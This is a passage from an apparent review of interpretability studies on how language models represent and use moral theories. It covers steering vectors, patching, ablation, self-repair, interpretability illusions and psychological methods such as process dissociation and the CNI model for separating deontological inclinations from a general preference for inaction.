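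At the natural length, specificity was 0.03 in Llama and 0.02 in the other two models, but only Llama's interval was narrow enough to place it below the margin. At twice that length, OLMo reached 0.14, while Llama and Qwen remained undetermined at 0.06 and 0.05. In OLMo, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one more, and answer quality fell too far. A second pair, built from instructions that named a theory without defining it, reached 0.12 at its natural length in OLMo. Xu and Sun attribute this mainly to unequal general strength, which also produced the false 0.05 in the invented example. The word "interchangeable" in their title therefore describes the weak vectors better than the strong ones.

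These conclusions also depend on language models as judges. A second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, put every prompting condition and every dose it checked in the same class as the first evaluator did. But the two agreed only weakly on individual Kantian scores, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for utilitarian scores. For OLMo and Qwen, they disagreed about whether steering raised or lowered the utilitarian score. Nobody checked the scores against human judgments. The large effect of prompting shows that the rubric can detect textbook Kantian and utilitarian answers, but it may miss smaller differences in how a model justifies a decision.

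### A request for some theory

To see why the vectors behaved so similarly, Xu and Sun split them into a part they share, s, and a part that distinguishes them, d:

v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d.

If the vectors are equally long, the shared part s and the distinguishing part d are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of each vector. d's share of that total is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between the vectors. The average cosine was 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, so d made up only about 5% of the squared length in Llama and Qwen and about 8% in OLMo.

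Xu and Sun interpret the shared part as a request to apply some theory. It aligned more closely with an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework than with a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the theories' definitions. Vectors for virtue ethics and two forms of social contract theory also shared it. Adding the vector for the non-moral paragraph left both scores unchanged, so extra text in the prompt doesn't explain the effects. The request may not be specifically ethical, because the part shared by an economic and a legal perspective had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the part shared by the moral theories.

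Most of this evidence concerns when the shared direction appears, so the label is partly another reverse inference. The label also leaves out some of what the direction does. Adding the shared part alone moved answers towards the Kantian side, by between a seventh and a third as much as prompting did, although a neutral request for any theory shouldn't favour one of them. A random vector of the same length also moved answers that way, by about a tenth as much as prompting, because it lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. The shared part had a clearly larger effect than the random vector only in OLMo.

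A model could be very sensitive to d even though d is small, so Xu and Sun steered along the axis between the theories by itself. At its natural length, this moved the scores apart by about a tenth as much as prompting did, no more than a random vector as long as the full theory vectors. At higher doses, it recovered between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's effect without an unacceptable loss of quality, while a random vector of comparable length recovered at most an eighth. Some information that distinguishes the theories therefore seems to affect the answers, but this is less certain because the second evaluator scored some of the edits along this axis at or below zero.

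Stronger steering did not match prompting's effect. Steering along the axis at eight times its natural length produced almost half of that effect in Llama and Qwen, but their answers deteriorated too much. In OLMo, every answer ran to the length limit.

### Why failure to steer has limited meaning

To check that a vector could pass the test, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way. The cosine between the two was only 0.2 to 0.5, so a much larger part of each vector was distinctive. At twice their natural length, their specificity was 0.28 in Llama, 0.22 in OLMo and 0.28 in Qwen, well above the margin of 1/12. The second evaluator's scores were also above the margin in all three models. Each vector moved answers towards its own tone, and together they recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the effect of asking for that tone.

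The tone result shows that single-layer steering can separate some competing targets, but it doesn't prove that the models lack separate processes for the two theories. A tone can show in almost every sentence, whereas applying a theory requires the model to select reasons and connect them to a decision, which may depend on information in more places than one vector can change.

Xu and Sun gave a model a neutral instruction, then replaced its activations at the prompt's final token, in every layer, with those from a run that had received a Kantian or utilitarian instruction. The model then predicted its next token as it would have after that instruction, but its complete answers recovered at most 2% of the separation that prompting produced. As the model wrote each later token, it could still use the activations at the rest of the prompt, which came from the neutral instruction. The moral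 theory in a prompted answer therefore seems to depend on the model's continued access to the instruction.

The choice of layer mattered less. Only one of 24 configurations at different layers and doses reached the margin. It was at layer 26 in Llama and had a specificity of 0.09. Vectors at nearby layers did not clearly reproduce this result. The effect came from the Kantian vector lowering the utilitarian score, while the utilitarian vector had almost no effect.

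All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might separate the theories more cleanly. Xu and Sun also scored only the reasoning expressed in the answers. Their test can show that two vectors have similar effects on what a model writes, but not how the model reached its decision, or whether the decision would change in a case where Kant and a utilitarian disagree.

### Calibrated control over a theory's name

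In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) report much stronger control over the same two theories. They look for places where a model uses the same attention heads for both theories but then different units in the feed-forward network. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and the feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

They trained probes on the deontology and utilitarianism subsets of ETHICS to find relevant heads. They chose units by measuring how closely each unit's input weights matched the model's output weights for the first token of "deontology" or "utilitarianism". A layer counted as a branch point if the two theories shared at least one head but their sets of units were not identical. This criterion is loose, since 25 of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat had shared heads, and about a fifth of the units in an average layer belonged to each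 theory alone.

To push the model towards utilitarianism, Yuan and colleagues removed the shared heads' influence on the deontology-only units and left the other units alone. They did the reverse to push it towards deontology. They then recorded the activations from each intervention and extracted two directions, u for utilitarianism and d for deontology, along which the variation in the two sets of activations differed most.

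These directions gave them finer control. A user specifies a weight for each theory, α_U and α_D, which add up to 1. As the model writes each token, the method makes the smallest change to the activations h that gives

(d − u) · h = log(α_D/α_U).

For a target of 80% utilitarianism and 20% deontology, the right-hand side is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. This calibrates an internal measurement, so whether the model's answers follow the chosen weights has to be tested.

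Yuan and colleagues tested it on 495 summaries of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. The prompt asked for a verdict and then a one-sentence reason that had to begin "From a [deontology or utilitarianism] perspective". Their main measure compares the probabilities of the first tokens of the two theories' names immediately after "From a":

U = p(utilitarianism) / [p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology)].

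A second measure counts which theory the finished answer mentions. Both measure naming.

| Average U | Llama | Vicuna | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62% | 81% | 58% |
| Pushed towards utilitarianism | 84% | 61% | 89% |
| Pushed towards deontology | 20% | 15% | 16% |

The interventions worked as intended in Llama and Yi. In Vicuna, steering towards utilitarianism made the model name that theory less often than it did without steering, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a "milder response". With the finer method, Llama's average stayed within five percentage points of every target. Vicuna missed by up to 14 points, even with an extra step to help it distinguish targets above and below 50%.

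This is good evidence of specificity for naming. Because U is a ratio, a general push to name any theory cancels out. In Llama, the two interventions differ by 64 percentage points on the same measure (84% − 20%), which is the sort of comparison the competing-target test requires.

The evidence that the model uses the theory it names is weaker. The units came from a search based on the theories' names, and the main outcome is the probability of producing those names, so an intervention that affected only vocabulary could score very well. The required format also puts the verdict before the reason, so the model has already written its decision when it names a theory. The edits could have influenced the verdict, but neither measure records whether it changed.

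Yuan and colleagues asked people whether 100 justifications from each of two models matched the theory named at the start. The raters thought that 81% of Llama's and 85% of Vicuna's did. But steering could produce this result by affecting only the choice of opening phrase, because a model that has written "From a utilitarian perspective" will tend to continue with utilitarian reasons. The raters also saw the theory's name, which may have influenced how they read vague justifications. Asking them to identify the theory with its name removed would have been a stricter check.

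A further test asked Llama to choose between two principles without naming the theories: never violating rights or duties, and maximising welfare even if that violates a right. At utilitarian targets of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, Llama chose the welfare principle 88%, 60%, 35% and 13% of the time. This suggests that the edits affect more than the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism". However, all 495 runs used the same question about principles in general, with the duty principle labelled A and the welfare principle labelled B. The edits may only have made Llama more likely to answer A or B, as Xu and colleagues' probe directions did. Swapping the letters would test for this.

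These results conflict less with Xu and Sun's than the two titles suggest. Xu and Sun derived the vectors that failed the competing-target test by comparing each theory with a neutral instruction. Yuan and colleagues designed their directions to separate the theories from each other. When Xu and Sun built an axis for that purpose, it had some effect at high doses. The experiments also used different models, and Yuan and colleagues edited many layers instead of one.

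Yuan and colleagues found that Llama mostly failed to follow percentages in a prompt, such as 70% deontology and 30% utilitarianism. When the prompt gave one theory all the weight, Llama named that theory almost every time. Xu and Sun's instructions were closer to these single-theory prompts, so the studies don't disagree about whether prompting works.

The two studies disagree about what steering can achieve. Yuan and colleagues describe their method as control of moral reasoning, but Xu and Sun found that, within their quality limits, even a direction built to separate the theories produced less than half of prompting's effect on reasoning. A researcher could test whether the method or the measure explains the difference by letting models steered with Yuan and colleagues' method answer freely, without the required opening phrase, and scoring every answer for both theories. If only the naming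 results replicated, "moral reasoning" would be the wrong description of what the method controls.

### Distinct directions with similar effects

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined six moral systems in 13 models. The systems' directions were distinguishable but interchangeable, and they all lay in a shared low-dimensional space. This helps explain how a probe could separate moral theories even when steering with them has similar effects. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters, so the similarity is not confined to small models.

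A simple model shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a Kantian vector has the coordinates (0.97, 0.22) and a utilitarian one has (0.97, −0.22). A probe can tell them apart perfectly from the sign of the second coordinate. If the model's answer depends only on the first coordinate, adding either vector has the same effect. The study also found differences that depended on the target, so the real directions weren't perfect substitutes. This is consistent with the partial separation in the other two studies.

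The agreement with Xu and Sun is not fully independent evidence, because they cite a workshop paper by Weilun Xu, Alexander Rusnak and Frédéric Kaplan that appears to be an earlier or later version of the same work. The workshop paper reports substitution among six moral systems in eleven models.

The two studies also interpret the shared part differently. Xu and Sun interpret it as a request to apply a theory, while *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* calls it an endorsement subspace. The latter paper found that moral steering changes endorsement and the emphasis on particular theories at similar rates. It also found the subspace in base models, and that supervised fine-tuning on example responses reshaped it more than later training on preferences.

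Both interpretations could be correct, because the directions may capture different things. An endorsement direction should make a model more or less willing to approve of the heater letter. A request direction should make the model explain its decision by applying a moral theory, whether it approves or refuses. Xu and Sun didn't score verdicts, so their results can't distinguish the two kinds of direction. To see which description better fits their shared vector, researchers could add it while the model answers a varied set of requests, and score approval separately from the use of either theory.

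## Patching and ablation

Researchers use patching and ablation to test whether information that a probe can find also affects the model's verdict. Patching replaces activations with ones from another prompt, and ablation removes part of what is already there. Both stay closer to the model's normal operation than steering does. Steering can change a model's answers by pushing its activations to values they never reach on ordinary text, so it doesn't show that the model normally uses the steered direction.

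### Framing before and after instruction tuning

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a workshop submission at the machine-learning conference ICML. They compared the pretrained version of Gemma-3-4B, which had only learned to predict text, with its instruction-tuned version. They wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*.

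For each version, they recorded the model's logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities, so this difference is the log of the odds of "Yes" against "No". The verdict shift is the difference for the sympathetic version minus the difference for the condemning one.

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
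|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy for framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average verdict shift | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |

A probe could identify the framing in both models, but only the tuned model's verdicts depended on it. Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning connected an existing representation to the verdict. Some very large shifts raise the tuned model's average, but even the median shift of 6.83 multiplies the odds of "Yes" by more than 900.

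The result for tuned models is solid because ten of them, from three families, shifted in the same direction. The result for pretrained models comes from a single model, and it may arise simply because a pretrained model hasn't learned to answer questions, so its preference between "Yes" and "No" hardly changes with the prompt. The confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation of the shift across dilemmas was about 0.6 logits in the pretrained model and 14 in the tuned one.

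Konrad and colleagues also warn that one way of loading Gemma-3 silently gives it random output weights, which would erase any verdict shift without affecting the probes. They used a loader that avoids the problem, but a positive control would address both worries by checking that the pretrained model, given the same question, favours "Yes" more for an obvious kindness than for an atrocity.

The framing here relies on sympathy for someone in the story, which doesn't correspond to a moral theory. In one dilemma, a leader uses a weapon that will kill about 80% of the world's population. Both versions of the story appeal to outcomes. In the sympathetic version, the leader explains that every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people. In the condemning version, a refugee boy describes how the weapon killed him and his family.

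The two versions also contain different facts, so a changed verdict could be a reasonable response to new information. In another dilemma, the sympathetic version praises a servant who dies holding a door shut, and the condemning version criticises the family that used him. A model that rated the servant's conduct favourably and the family's unfavourably would add to the verdict shift even if tone had no effect.

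### Moving the verdict and removing heads

To find where the tuned model's verdict changes, Konrad and colleagues ran it on one version of a dilemma and copied its activations at the last token, at layer 20 of 34, into a run on the other version. They measured

recovery = (patched − original) / (source − original),

where each term is a gap between "Yes" and "No". A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it moved the verdict all the way. They used the 83 dilemmas in which the two versions differed by at least 2 logits, because the ratio is unstable when the denominator is small.

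Copying condemning activations into sympathetic runs gave an average recovery of 0.885, and copying in the other direction gave 0.521. If the sympathetic version of a dilemma scored +2 and the condemning version −10, the first patch would move the sympathetic score to −8.6, and the second would move the condemning score to −3.7. Konrad and colleagues suggest that condemnation transfers more easily because the model already leans toward it. The model gave even the abstract versions an average score of about −8.

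So by layer 20, the activations at the last token contain much of what determines the verdict. But the patch copies every difference between the two texts that has reached this position, including differences in the narrator, the facts and any verdict the model has begun to form.

Next, they looked for attention heads that carry the shift. They scored each head by how far its output moved from the "No" direction towards the "Yes" direction when the framing changed from condemning to sympathetic. They then replaced the output of each of the ten highest-scoring heads with that head's average output. The verdict shift fell by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. As a control, they ablated ten random sets of ten other heads, spread over the layers in the same way. This changed the shift by +0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95, so the number of heads ablated can't explain the drop.

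The 59% may be somewhat too high, because Konrad and colleagues chose the heads and measured their effect on the same dilemmas. It is also unclear what the heads carry. They were selected because they pushed the output towards "Yes", so they might pass on a verdict that other components had already reached. If ablating the same heads damaged the model's answers to factual yes-or-no questions just as much, the heads would be carrying answers in general.

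Konrad and colleagues also compared the average difference between the framings with the direction from "No" to "Yes". At layer 25, the cosine similarity was 0.31 in the tuned model and 0.04 in the pretrained one. They interpret this as the tuned model making the framing available to the verdict. But the similarity was also below 0.05 at layer 20 of the tuned model, even though patching there strongly shifted the verdict, so low similarity at a layer doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information there.

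The average framing direction may not matter much by itself. In *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier version of the project with 40 dilemmas, steering along this direction recovered less than 5% of the gap between verdicts. In the later version, removing the four directions along which the framing difference varied most at layer 20 reduced the shift by 76%, compared with at most 23% for four random directions.

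### "Moral" heads that also judge tents and manners

Liga and colleagues show how much a good comparison can change the description of such heads. They wrote pairs of short phrases, such as comforting and mocking a crying child, and had 14 models complete each phrase with an evaluation. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the better version into the worse one and measured how much the evaluation changed. In each model, they picked the ten heads whose effects differed most between moral pairs and neutral controls.

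They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs that five annotators had checked. Some pairs were moral, and others concerned prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the other pairs (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). Ablating the heads removed a median of 23% of the models' preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on the others.

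The heads matter to moral verdicts. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, ablating them removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. A researcher who had tested only moral prompts would have had good causal evidence for the incorrect name "moral heads".

The study also contains a better-controlled case of information that is present but little used. A classifier given the output of these heads identified which of the five kinds of norm a pair involved with 83% accuracy, and it did equally well with ten random heads. Yet when Liga and colleagues removed or altered the direction associated with moral words in eight of the models, the preference on moral pairs usually fell by only 2% to 11%.

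### When an ablation changes nothing

Shi found that ablating the framing direction had almost no selective effect, and redundancy was one possible reason. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe an active form of redundancy. When they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much a model compensates when a single attention head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found such compensation in several families of models, but the amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work, and sometimes a model did better without the head.

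Part of the compensation, possibly 30%, happens without a backup component, because models rescale their activations before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller overall, so the rescaling amplifies what remains.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair was there before the ablation. They studied four models judging whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (none) to −1 (reversed). Within this range, the contribution of most of the later components they tested followed a straight line,

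E(λ) = own + γλ.

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the signal even in the intact model. Of 81 components, 52 were counterweights. Suppose a neuron raises the log-odds of refusal by 1.0 and a counterweight responds by lowering them by 0.4. Deleting the neuron's signal also removes the counterweight's response, so the log-odds fall by only 0.6, even though no new component has become active. This 0.6 is the neuron's net effect, and is too low only as an estimate of its direct effect.

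If ablating direction D doesn't change a model's refusal to write the heater letter, the researcher can't yet conclude that the model doesn't use D. She could ablate likely backups at the same time, or check whether changes in later components offset the loss.

### When a patch works by the wrong route

Patches can also produce false positives. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a single direction can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with an input x, three hidden neurons and an output y:

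h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first neuron varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal. A run with x = 1 has h = (1, 0, 1). Patching it from a run with x = 3, along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, gives h = (2, 1, 1) and an output of 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, the same as if the input had been 3. The difference in the first neuron has made the second one nonzero. Copying the first two neurons in full gives h = (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

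Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to somebody, with "Mary" as the right answer. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer so that patching it would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. The patch removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the patch removed only 13.5%. A direction trained on the activations passed between layers kept nearly all of its effect in the same check.

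Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues partly concede the objection for the three-neuron network, where rotating the axes turns the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal. They reply that a similar redescription in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components. If patching a direction has a far larger effect than patching the entire layer containing it, the difference needs an explanation, whether or not it is called an illusion.

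The main patch in *Decoded but Unused* copied all the activations at one position, so it avoids this problem. The experiment that removed four framing directions is more vulnerable to it, and Konrad and colleagues left a comparison with trained directions to later work.

### Several explanations for the same results

Even without such errors, incompatible explanations may fit the results equally well. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification mainly affects probes and other predictive methods, because many classifiers can fit the same activations. For example, one might rely on rules and another on tone. Researchers can reduce the problem by restricting which explanations they allow. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and patching. It occurs when a model has several routes to the same behaviour, each sufficient alone, so researchers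 need more targeted interventions.

Their minimal example of overdetermination can be adapted to refusals. Suppose component A is active when a request breaks a rule, component B is active when it would harm someone, and the model refuses if either is active. Suppose also that every request in the test either breaks a rule and would harm someone, or does neither. If the researcher ablates only one component, the model still refuses all the harmful, rule-breaking requests because the other is active.

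Three explanations now fit perfectly: A alone, B alone, or both. The first sounds deontological and the second consequentialist. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. To separate them, the researcher can switch on A during a request that breaks no rule and harms nobody. If the model refuses, B alone is the wrong explanation. Switching on B in the same way can rule out A alone. She could also write requests that break a rule without harming anyone.

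In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the routes. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend reporting every explanation that the experiments don't rule out. They also distinguish a component's effect, which an experiment can determine, from the claim that the mechanism is located in that component. The 59% figure measures the effect of those ten heads, but it doesn't show that the model's sensitivity to framing is located in them.

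### Testing a "duty" direction

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from findings like these to a mechanism, based on problems that neuroscientists encountered first. In an invented example of how they apply, a researcher finds that direction D at layer 18 of a model predicts with 93% accuracy whether a request would require the model to lie. D is also active when the model refuses to write the heater letter, so she calls it a "duty" direction. Hu and colleagues also warn that every result depends on how one measures it, so before applying the principles she should check that the finding holds with new wording and other ways of scoring a refusal.

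The first principle is to treat the unit of explanation, such as a single neuron or direction, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons that are individually selective for it. To check whether a model also carries the relevant information outside the direction D, the researcher should remove D from the activations and train a new probe on what is left. If the new probe is almost as accurate as the original, D is only one of several directions that carry the information, and she should study them together.

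The second is to distinguish information the system uses from information it only represents. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. To test whether the model uses D, she needs two prompts that differ only in whether somebody ran the safety test. She can copy D's value from the truthful case into the run that asks for a lie. If the model becomes much more willing to write the letter, and the patch passes Makelov and colleagues' check, the model uses D. If its willingness doesn't change, she should repeat the test with likely backups ablated.

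The third principle separates causal relevance from causal role. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing is disrupted at once, but after permanent damage to the region they recover. The immediate effect partly reflects disruption elsewhere, so it is a poor guide to what the region does. A successful patch of D is similarly compatible with several roles, which predict different activity:

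| What D might carry | A harmless lie the model agrees to tell | Dangerous but true instructions it refuses to give | Dangerous but true instructions it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request requires a lie | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Someone may get hurt | Inactive | Active | Active |
| The model is about to refuse | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

She can then switch D on during a truthful and harmless request. If D registers lies, the model should treat the statement as false, for instance by calling it inaccurate when she asks. If D carries only the decision to refuse, the model should refuse but still describe the statement as accurate.

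The researcher can next test how these roles are organised. When researchers silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover in time for the movement, which suggested that each side can restore the other. In the model, the researcher might suppose that an earlier component detects the false statement, that D registers that the model would be the one asserting it, and that a later component produces the refusal. She can test this by patching the earlier component while holding D at its original value. If the refusal still changes, some of the information affects it without passing through D.

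The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and reconsider the unit of explanation accordingly. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different features that span much the same space. She should repeat the experiments in other models, and with broken promises instead of lies. Another model might have no direction resembling D but still detect false assertions and refuse because of them. The explanation should then refer to the detection of false assertions rather than to D. If D responds to lies but not to broken promises, "duty" is the wrong name for it even in the first model.

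## Verdicts and written reasoning

A model's behaviour can make a reverse inference more or less plausible before anyone examines its internal activity. Suppose the researcher finds that the model stops refusing when a request falls outside a rule against lying, but that its refusals barely depend on how many people a faulty heater would injure. She might raise her prior for rule-following from 0.2 to 0.5. If activity in direction D has a Bayes factor of 3.2, the posterior is then 0.76 instead of 0.44. But if D is active because the model is refusing, she has counted the refusal as evidence twice.

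Inferring a process from behaviour is also a reverse inference, as Greene's response times illustrated. A refusal, as evidence of a process, therefore has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate too.

### Why one dilemma can't separate the theories

In the footbridge dilemma, people who move away from the utilitarian answer necessarily move towards the deontological one. If time pressure makes people less willing to push the stranger, it could have strengthened their objection to harm or weakened their concern for the five people at risk. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) points out that the verdicts can't show which. The verdict also doesn't show which considerations were outweighed. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports evidence that people who give deontological answers are still sensitive to utilitarian considerations.

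Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, measured the two inclinations separately with process dissociation, a method from memory research. It compares "incongruent" dilemmas, where the theories disagree, with "congruent" ones, where both reject the harm. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, quote one of the pairs. A driver can avoid a mother and child only by swerving into an old lady. In the congruent version, a group of children stands where the old lady was, so swerving would also do more harm overall.

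The method assumes that outcomes settle the answer with probability U. If they don't, an objection to causing harm settles it with probability D (a number, unrelated to the direction D in the heater case). If neither does, the person accepts the harm. The rejection rates are then

p(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

p(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U)D.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

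U = p(reject | congruent) − p(reject | incongruent)

D = p(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones has U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D = 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86.

The equations assume that outcomes come first, so D applies only to the cases that outcomes have not already settled. So although D is almost three times U, duty may not matter almost three times as much to this person as outcomes do. If the objection to harm came first, the incongruent rejection rate would itself be D, or 0.6, and U would be 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The same answers would then make outcomes look more influential than duty.

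The assumed order can also affect whether an experimental manipulation appears selective. Conway and Gawronski found that cognitive load reduced U and left D unchanged, while a manipulation that increased empathy raised D and left U unchanged. This looks like a double dissociation, which is more informative than a count of utilitarian verdicts. But suppose load lowers U from 0.3 to 0.2 in the example while D stays at 0.86. The rejection rates become 0.89 and 0.69. With the objection to harm first, these rates give D = 0.69 and U = 0.64, so load would appear to have raised D as well as lowered U.

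The method also assumes that U and D are the same in both kinds of dilemma. This assumption could fail if a person finds it harder to compare an old lady with a mother and child than to see that hitting a group of children is worse.

Process dissociation can detect changes that a simple count misses. Ludwig and colleagues found that dilemmas in which the harm was a means to the good outcome, or in which the agent caused it directly, raised D (the deontological parameter) and lowered U (the utilitarian parameter). They are more confident about what U measures than about what D measures. D may reflect an aversion to harmful acts or deliberate use of a moral principle, and only the second clearly counts as applying a rule.

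### A general preference for inaction

Under process dissociation, someone who rejects 60% of proposed acts without considering duties or outcomes would have U = 0 and D = 0.6, and would be wrongly classed as moderately deontological. It would be easy to make the same mistake with a chatbot whose training has made it quick to refuse.

Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the CNI model in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* to address this problem. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). To separate N from I, researchers need some dilemmas in which a norm requires action and others in which a norm forbids it. Process dissociation uses only the second kind, as in *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*.

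Suppose the person in the earlier example also answers dilemmas in which a norm requires acting. The table gives invented rates of choosing not to act.

| | Benefits of acting exceed costs | Costs of acting exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Norm requires acting | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The difference between the columns gives C = 0.30. The difference between the rows, 0.14, equals (1 − C)N, so N = 0.14/0.7 = 0.20. When a norm requires acting and the benefits exceed the costs, only a general preference for inaction can prevent action, so the inaction rate of 0.46 equals (1 − C)(1 − N)I and I ≈ 0.82. The first row contains the same rates that gave D = 0.86, but these estimates indicate that most of that apparent deontological inclination was a preference for inaction.

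The CNI model assumes an order too, with consequences first, then norms, then inaction. It also has too few dilemmas to give reliable estimates for one person, so psychologists usually compare groups. This is less of a problem with a language model, which can answer thousands of prompts. In the heater company example, the researcher could add cases in which the language model has promised to send a safety notice, and vary whether sending it would do more good than harm. If the language model often declined to send the notice whatever the consequences, its refusal to write the false letter would be weaker evidence of a rule against lying.

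Even then, a refusal rate of 0.6 might mean that the model is inconsistent on every prompt, or that it always refuses 60% of them and never refuses the rest. The equations don't distinguish between these cases, although the second is a reason to look for what the refused prompts have in common. It also matters whose answers the researchers score. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas to measure the inclinations of human participants, so its scores describe the people and not the models.

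If a model had high C and N, its verdicts would depend on both outcomes and norms. This is useful to know before looking for directions that carry the two kinds of information. But such a model could reach those verdicts by relying on what it has learned about which verdict usually goes with each kind of story, without applying a norm or comparing outcomes.

### Verdicts that follow the wording

Small changes in wording can change a model's moral judgments. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether words such as "must" make models identify obligations where people don't. "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is reasonable advice, but few people would call it a duty. They took 445 items from each of several datasets and compared versions with and without such words.

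On everyday items from the commonsense part of ETHICS, GPT-4o classified 2% of sentences as expressing an obligation without these words and 98% with them. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0% to 54%. "Must not" had much the same effect as "must". People and GPT-4o also rated how strong an obligation each sentence expressed, from 0 to 5:

| | People, without the word | People, with the word | GPT-4o, without the word | GPT-4o, with the word |
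|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology items | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |
| Commonsense items | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |

People also responded to the wording, which is reasonable, since someone who writes "must" is asserting an obligation. But GPT-4o's ratings depended on almost nothing else. Without the added word, it rated even the deontology items 0.30 on average, though people saw a fairly strong obligation in them.

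Park and colleagues' main question, whether each sentence was "deontic", somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a linguist could answer yes for any sentence that uses "must" to express a requirement. But they also found the effect when they asked whether the sentence was an obligation, and when they asked whether it mandated compliance in all cases. A researcher who builds a "duty" direction from sentences containing "must" should therefore expect it to track the word, and checking the direction against the model's own judgments of obligation would not expose the error.

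Rewording also affects comparisons between models and people. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly changed 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's less closely, though the size of the drop varied between models. One explanation is that the models had learned the published scenarios, or very similar ones, along with typical responses.

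Verdicts on famous dilemmas are especially weak evidence of how a model reached them. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced the human difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas on Greene's own scenarios. This does not show that GPT-3.5 has the emotional response that Greene proposed in people, because its training text probably contained many discussions of why pushing the stranger seems worse than hitting the switch.

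### Telling competence from imitation

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues propose tests for what co-author Joshua May calls moral competence. According to the UAB Reporter, they want questions that models have not seen before and that make it hard to guess the answer the questioner wants. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

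They also recommend repeating each scenario in different wordings and formats. In one case they cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief reply. If a model's answers fit a rule against lying in only one format, the model might still be applying the rule there, but a claim about how it reasons in general would have to cover both formats.

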